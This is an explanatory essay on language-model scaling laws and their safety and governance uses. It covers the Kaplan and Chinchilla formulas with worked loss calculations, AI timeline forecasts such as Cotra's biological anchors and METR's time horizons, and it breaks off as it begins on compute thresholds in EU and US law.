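# Safety and governance benefits of publicly known scaling laws

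## What scaling laws say and which results were made public

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) presented the first widely used set, mostly from work at OpenAI. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, revised an important part of that set.

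A developer can use these formulas to estimate from small, cheap models how well a much larger one will perform. Publication let people outside the companies make similar estimates. Forecasters have used the formulas to guess when AI might reach a given level, and legislators have written laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Competitors also learned from the papers what to build and how to allocate their computing budgets. How much the public gained, and whether the gain was worth a faster race, depends largely on what the formulas contain.

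### Loss, parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model slightly to make that token more probable. Large models are trained this way on trillions of tokens.

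Loss measures a model's prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over a large body of unseen text is the pretraining loss. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is never fully predictable.

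Three quantities drive the loss down. Parameters, written N, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training tokens, written D, are the amount of text it processes. Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the Transformer, the standard design of language models, a simple rule connects them:

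C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a detailed count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10 percent. So anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute without access to the company's machines.

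### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models on text from the web, varying the size from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and the data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When nothing else limited the model, the loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute. For model size, the law is L = (K/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and K is a fitted constant. The laws for data and compute have the same form with different constants, and the exponent in each law determines how fast the loss falls.

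| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling, as a share of before | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% | 84% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 94% | 80% |
| Training compute, spent optimally | 0.050 | 97% | 89% |

These exponents are small. Taken literally, the one for compute means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2 to the power of 20). The result was useful because the trends were regular. Some held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. Models of equal size whose ratio of width to depth differed by a factor of 40 had losses within a few percent of each other. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which is easy to extend.

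The trend is not guaranteed to continue. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from it at the upper end of their data, but wrote that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls scaling laws local empirical models because their slopes can vary with experimental conditions.

The paper also contained advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit that advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

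### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were far too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best use of a fixed compute budget in three ways. One method took models of fixed size and varied the length of training. Another held compute fixed at nine levels, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and looked for the size with the lowest loss at each. The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the results:

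L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is inherently unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The best split of a compute budget C minimizes L while holding 6ND equal to C. The minimum lies where a times the size penalty equals b times the data penalty. If the size penalty is much smaller than the data penalty, the model is too big for its data, and more text would have helped more than more parameters. The optimal N grows as C to the power b/(a+b), and the optimal D as C to the power a/(a+b). Since a and b are close, both powers are near one half. All three methods gave roughly this answer, with optimal model size growing as compute to the power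 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper. In practice, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind then tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less compute to run. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. A panel of competitive forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4 percent. The comparison covers only one large scale, a limitation noted in the paper, but DeepMind made its prediction before training Chinchilla and the result supported it.

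Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier paper's error to its reliance on small models and its use of a training schedule of the same length for every model, which made the results of shorter runs worse than they could have been. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to the 2020 team's parameter count, which left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one.

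The 2022 formula had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to replicate the fit at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. DeepMind had not released the underlying numbers, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in one of the paper's graphs. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the model that DeepMind had actually trained. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs. One of the lead authors of the DeepMind paper traced the problem to a setting that had made the fitting software stop too early, and rounding in the printed exponents had made it worse. The corrected formula is:

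L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It brings the third method back into line with the others, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice stayed the same even though the equation changed. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found the advice robust. Following the advice gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model, which is lower for a smaller one.

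### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula gives a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752, for a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The table shows the result, with Gopher for comparison.

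| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |

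Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, less than 3 percent. Perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, falls from 7.2 to 6.8. The reduction is small in percentage terms because most of the loss is the floor of 1.8172, which no amount of training removes. The extra compute eliminates a third of the loss above that floor.

In the row for Gopher, the data penalty is more than twice the size penalty, a sign that the model was trained on too little text. According to the same formula, a balanced model with 46 billion parameters and 0.91 trillion training tokens would match Gopher's loss using 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what Gopher used. A laboratory following the 2020 advice could therefore save roughly half its training compute by adopting the allocation rule in the 2022 paper.

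The formula is based on models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the example extrapolates well beyond that, so these figures are uncertain. With the constants DeepMind first published, the same two steps give 1.937 and 1.865, a fall of 0.072. The estimated floor also has a standard error of 0.03, more than half the gain in the example. But an error in the floor shifts both predictions together, so the difference between two models is probably more reliable than either prediction alone.

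### What the formulas leave out

Loss measures a model's average performance on text. A prediction of loss doesn't show whether the model can write working software or help design a pathogen, and governments worry mostly about practical abilities like these. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but the relationship was imperfect even in DeepMind's own comparison. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection, yet did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Later attempts to predict individual abilities from loss have had mixed results.

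The formulas also cover only pretraining. Post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems step by step, comes afterwards and does not affect the pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

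How much this omission matters has varied over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If he is right, someone who followed only the loss curve would have missed most of that progress. A change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens may distort the comparison, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports his inference. It places a speed-up in capabilities at about the time when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and models that reason in text before answering. Those changes arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate,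 and one of the four measures that Epoch AI examined shows no speed-up.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. A scaling law describes one way of training models, so when somebody finds a better way, the constants change and the old formula becomes too pessimistic. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quantified this progress for image recognition. Matching the performance of AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Hernandez and Brown also observed that gains from better methods multiply with gains from better hardware.

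Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference model. If methods have become ten times more efficient since then, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

The multiplier is hard to know. An earlier estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts, put the gain for language models at about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, to estimate how much capability increases with compute alone. They subtracted the effect of compute from the improvement among leading models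 and counted the rest as algorithmic progress. Because the scores come from finished models, this figure should include gains from post-training, which an estimate based on loss would miss.

The sixfold figure is a central estimate, and the plausible yearly gain ranges from none (a factor of 1) to 50-fold, depending on the model family. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, which they lacked the data to test. The uncertainty compounds each year. Two years after the reference model, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP if the yearly gain is threefold and 3.6 × 10^26 if it is sixfold. A law or company policy that counts raw FLOP doesn't account for this growth, while one that counts effective compute depends on a disputed estimate of it.

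### Scaling laws and trends over time

A scaling law is different from a trend over calendar time, though both often appear as a smooth line on a graph. A scaling law has compute, data or model size on its horizontal axis and is used to predict how well a model will perform with a given amount. A time trend has dates on that axis, so it combines how fast companies increase their spending with how fast chips and methods improve. The trend can break when any of these rates changes, even if the scaling law still holds.

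In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Such a graph cannot by itself distinguish better methods from larger compute budgets, because it doesn't show the compute used to train each model.

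Time trends in capability have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the results up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results, because reasoning models arrived just then. Using a scaling law to forecast when something will happen therefore also requires assumptions about future spending and methods, and the forecast can be no better than those assumptions.

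### Three kinds of published information

Companies and researchers have published three rather different things under the name of scaling, and they differ in who can use them.

The most general finding, and the main message of OpenAI's 2020 paper, is that using more compute sensibly lowers the loss by a predictable amount. Forecasters can use this finding for years, and so can investors deciding whether to pay for a larger computing cluster. Some version of the idea would have been public without OpenAI, because Joel Hestness and colleagues had already published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* in 2017.

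The Chinchilla paper covers a more specific topic, how best to spend a compute budget. Its method is close to a recipe for competitors, and it did spread among them. The calculation above suggests that the method gave a laboratory that had been building models like Gopher the equivalent of about twice the compute. Outsiders benefit less directly. They can use the method to estimate how strong a model a given amount of compute could produce, which helps when drafting rules about compute.

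The most sensitive scaling results show where a company's newest models stand on the curve. OpenAI published results of this kind, its own loss measurements, in November 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Rivals can tell from these losses how far ahead or behind they are, but not how to reach the same losses. Everyone else can see how fast the field is moving now, which older papers can't show.

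Even if a published result was useful to safety or government, publication may not have been necessary. Judging each case requires knowing who used the result, for what, and whether the benefit would have arisen if the result had stayed private or gone only to a regulator. The answers will often be uncertain because they depend on what would have happened otherwise, and another laboratory might have published the same thing a few months later.

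Publication seems to have been essential to correcting the Chinchilla formula. Epoch AI could recompute the paper's equation only because the graph was public. DeepMind had little reason to recheck it, since it had trained Chinchilla at the right ratio anyway. A regulator with the same document might have refitted the curve, but regulators don't usually do that work. The correction had the modest benefit of giving everyone who forecasts with the formula, including competitors, a more accurate version.

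METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of the middle course, disclosure to a trusted outsider. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other AI developers. The public therefore saw METR's judgment without most of the evidence behind it, and rivals received little they could use. How well this substitutes for publication depends on how far one trusts a single reader. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Additional readers would therefore have been especially useful.

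## Timeline forecasts: Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report and its successors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, released a draft report called "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors". TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report was an early attempt by someone outside the AI companies to use a published scaling law to forecast when such AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

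Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, and then the year when a developer could afford that much.

### How much compute would it take?

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

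| Anchor | What sets the required compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized model, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after about 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after about 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
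| Genome | Training a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^16. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10^24 FLOP, only a few times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The evolution anchor is more than 10^40 FLOP.

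The neural network anchors, which receive most of the weight in Cotra's forecast, rely on scaling laws. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 operations per second of work, ten times her estimate for the brain. From that she derived the model's parameter count, N, and then estimated how much data it would need, largely using the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says that she assumed data must grow in proportion to N^0.8. This exponent equals the ratio of the Kaplan paper's exponents for parameters and data (0.076/0.095), which is the rate at which data must grow with N to keep either from limiting the other.

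The remaining ingredient is the effective horizon length, the time a model must act before it finds out whether it did well. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, whereas one that learns to run scientific projects might wait months. The required compute is then:

training compute = F × H × D

Here F is the number of operations per second of work, H is the horizon in seconds and D is the number of data points. One reader of Cotra's update cites the report's median for D as 22 trillion. If F is 10^16 and H is 32 seconds, the logarithmic midpoint of the short range, the product of the three is about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Each step from a short to a medium to a long horizon multiplies the product by a thousand. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

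Only the exponent in the data rule comes from a scaling law, though the report also relied on the general finding that adding compute keeps improving models. Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough to produce a transformative model, given a large but not astronomical amount of compute. The other inputs come from neuroscience and judgment, and the horizon length is close to a guess.

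### When could someone afford it?

To get from compute to dates, Cotra projected three trends:

- **Hardware price.** A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double roughly every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithmic efficiency.** She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, or an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year.
- **Spending.** She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, with the figure then doubling every two years until it reached 1 percent of US economic output.

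Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the largest affordable training run in each year, and algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a transformative model. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of Cotra's distribution of compute requirements that lies below the affordable amount. Her median was about 2050 (some later accounts give 2053), with a probability of roughly 15 percent by 2036. When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the forecast and that the numbers were still in flux.

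In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15 percent probability by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. Programming and machine learning experiments also give quick feedback, which made it more plausible that training on short tasks would suffice. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

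The Chinchilla paper, by contrast, pushed her toward later dates. It has data growing in proportion to N, whereas she had used N^0.8. A model with a thousand times as many parameters as an existing one would therefore need a thousand times the data instead of about 250 times, and so four times the compute. Some readers objected that this was backwards, because DeepMind had found a way to reach any given loss with less compute. Both sides have a point, depending on what one holds fixed. Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so a greater need for data means a later date. Someone who instead fixes a target loss gets an earlier date. If the brain comparison is only a loose guide, fixing the loss is more natural.

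Either way, the exponent made little difference to the forecast date. At the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, a fourfold increase in the compute requirement delays the date by about one year. Her forecast depended far more on the general finding that scaling improves performance than on the details of the published formula.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which starts from the loss formula rather than from comparisons with the brain. It estimates how much compute a model would need to imitate human writing so well that a reader couldn't tell the difference.

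If the floor E in the Chinchilla formula is the unpredictability of human text, the rest of the loss, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities reads a human passage and must decide whether a human or the model wrote it. On average, each token adds L − E to the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of the human. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the judge needs a total of ln 99, or about 4.6, and so must read about 4.6/(L − E) tokens.

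The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a remainder of 0.157, so the judge needs only 29 tokens. With ten times the compute, the remainder is 0.104 and the judge needs 44 tokens. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the number of tokens needed by 1.5. For the judge to need 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, a model would need a remainder of 0.0046 and about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

Real readers are less perceptive than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a factor for how much more text a human needs. They then chose the length of text that a transformative task would require, such as the length of a scientific paper. The result is an upper bound on the compute needed. A model that can produce papers indistinguishable from a scientist's can presumably do the scientist's written work, but a developer might achieve the same ability with less compute.

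This forecast depends on published scaling laws more than the others do, since the formula supplies almost the whole estimate of required compute. But going from Chinchilla to 1,000 tokens means extrapolating over more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the target remainder of 0.0046 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.03 on the floor. So far the bound looks valid but loose. Models trained with far less than 10^32 FLOP now finish some tasks that take a person days, because reinforcement learning rewards success directly and doesn't require perfect imitation of human text.

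### Do biological anchors constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Cotra's method in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is closely related to transformative AI.) He pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level machines for about 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, the brain and an AI system use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency couldn't capture. Similarly, nobody could have worked out when aircraft would become possible by studying how much energy birds use.

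Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If very large-scale brute-force training would work by some year, a cleverer method could only make the date earlier. He had already presented the report to a general audience in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, where he called it, with caveats, the most informative forecast he knew of.

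I think of the disagreement as partly about arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

If effective compute grows as Cotra expected, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by 1.8 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors therefore give dates about three decades apart, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts. But these extremes have low weights and shift the forecast in opposite directions. Astral Codex Ten notes that using only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same dates as the full report.

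His expectation of a new paradigm has not come true so far, unless one counts reasoning models. But he seems to have been right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that before then, either deep learning would succeed or people would find something better, and the first now looks likely.

### How the forecasts have done

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the predicted date yet, but the inputs can be checked. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

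Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she projected. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, implied a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress toward a transformative model. Even without that adjustment, her efficiency forecast would have been much too slow. There was little public evidence on language models that could have corrected it.

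Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, also from Open Philanthropy, allowed for AI speeding up AI research and had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, the date moved to 2030. The structure of these models has therefore held up better than their inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized Cotra's report for treating growth rates as fixed when they were uncertain. This made the model overconfident, and it assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

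Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested forecasting more directly. In August 2021 he arranged a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on several AI benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (a set of high-school competition problems) and MMLU, tested language models.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
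| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% |

When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters didn't expect 50 percent until 2025. Google's Minerva reached that score in under a year. However, progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberate manipulation was slower than expected.

The scaling laws of 2020 had been public for a year and a half when the forecasters made these predictions. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update observed that the record scores came mostly from simple, known techniques and a lot of compute, which is the kind of progress that scaling laws should help people anticipate. But forecasters still had to guess how a lower loss would affect a mathematics score and how much companies would spend, because the published formula didn't predict either.

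### From compute to trends over time

Partly for that reason, many forecasters now extrapolate measured abilities over time. They can do this without estimating the brain's computing power, converting loss to practical skill, or knowing how much compute went into a model, which the leading companies often don't disclose.

The best-known example is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Cotra's report used "horizon" for a mostly unrelated concept, which concerned feedback during training.

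METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth has since accelerated. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and an analysis of the update, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated growth of about tenfold a year. The analysis also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending.

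The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year.

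Cotra, who now works at METR, has had trouble forecasting this trend. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would stay below about 40. By March she had abandoned that forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that she now expected more than 100. If a working week means 40 hours, the November result is well above her first forecast and below her second, though METR had changed the tasks in between and the year wasn't over.

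ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth may therefore have been easier to achieve than it looked.

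A bigger problem is that the tasks are tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update, which included tasks that call for judgment, also suggests this problem. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

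The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a broader trend. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Extending the best-score trend gave a projection of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, the top of that interval, according to Epoch AI's November newsletter.

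Outsiders can draw both trends without any scaling law if they can test the models, which weakens the case that forecasting today depends on companies publishing such laws. But a government can't use a time trend to predict the effect of limiting training compute. That still requires a formula like Chinchilla's, along with an estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Where the dates stand in late 2026

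Forecasts now differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In surveys Anthropic published in October, 91 percent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

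Cotra has since moved far from her old median. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. Because growth in training compute accounts for part of all progress, the rate of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled if AI research tools caused the speed-up. She puts the increase at two- to threefold. Research depends on compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, and AI must have multiplied the researchers' effective labor by four to nine. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. She writes that a naive extrapolation of the feedback loop implies superintelligence within a year.

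Each step in that chain is uncertain, and Cotra had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back. OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss, published later in November, are further evidence of a faster pace.

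The survey's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, including those requiring judgment that models still lack, while Cotra's extrapolation concerns a feedback loop within AI research, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The survey also came before the autumn's evidence. Even so, the spread is too wide for different definitions to explain fully.

### What the forecasts changed

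Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety work, so Cotra's report could directly influence grants, but her own account suggests the effect was modest. In 2022 she wrote that shorter timelines should in theory shift funding toward AI risk from areas such as biological risk. This made no difference in practice, because her organization already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess good grants. She expected the main change to be that she would stress the urgency of the work more forcefully when recruiting. She also became more interested in how much safety research limited AI systems could do in the months before more dangerous ones arrived. The report's original median may also have done some harm, if it led people to think they had until the 2050s.

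The effect on policy advocacy is easier to document. The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) used scaling laws to press Congress for safety legislation. News reports at the time claimed that the laws were breaking down. The group replied that outsiders couldn't judge this because the companies had not disclosed how much data and compute they used. It argued that even if progress slowed, superintelligence would arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, which still left little time. Published scaling laws gave the group an argument that legislators could follow, but Congress did not pass the legislation.

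The same article relies on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* extrapolated effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and beyond. The Center for AI Policy describes him as "now an AGI investor", and he had founded an investment fund with the same name as the essays. The same forecast was therefore used both to argue for safety laws and to justify investing in AI. It is less clear how much this sped up AI development, because a fund that buys existing shares mostly pays other investors, and the large technology companies had their own researchers to tell them that scaling worked.

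## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York each set what policy researchers call a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model's developer takes on duties such as publishing safety information or reporting serious incidents. These thresholds are the most direct legal use so far of the finding that more compute produces better models.

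### Why count operations?

A regulator can't examine every AI model closely, and nobody can test a model before it exists. It therefore needs a cheap way to decide which models to look at. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using training compute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More training compute gives a lower loss, as the scaling laws describe.
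2. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm when someone misuses them or when they fail.
3. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards.
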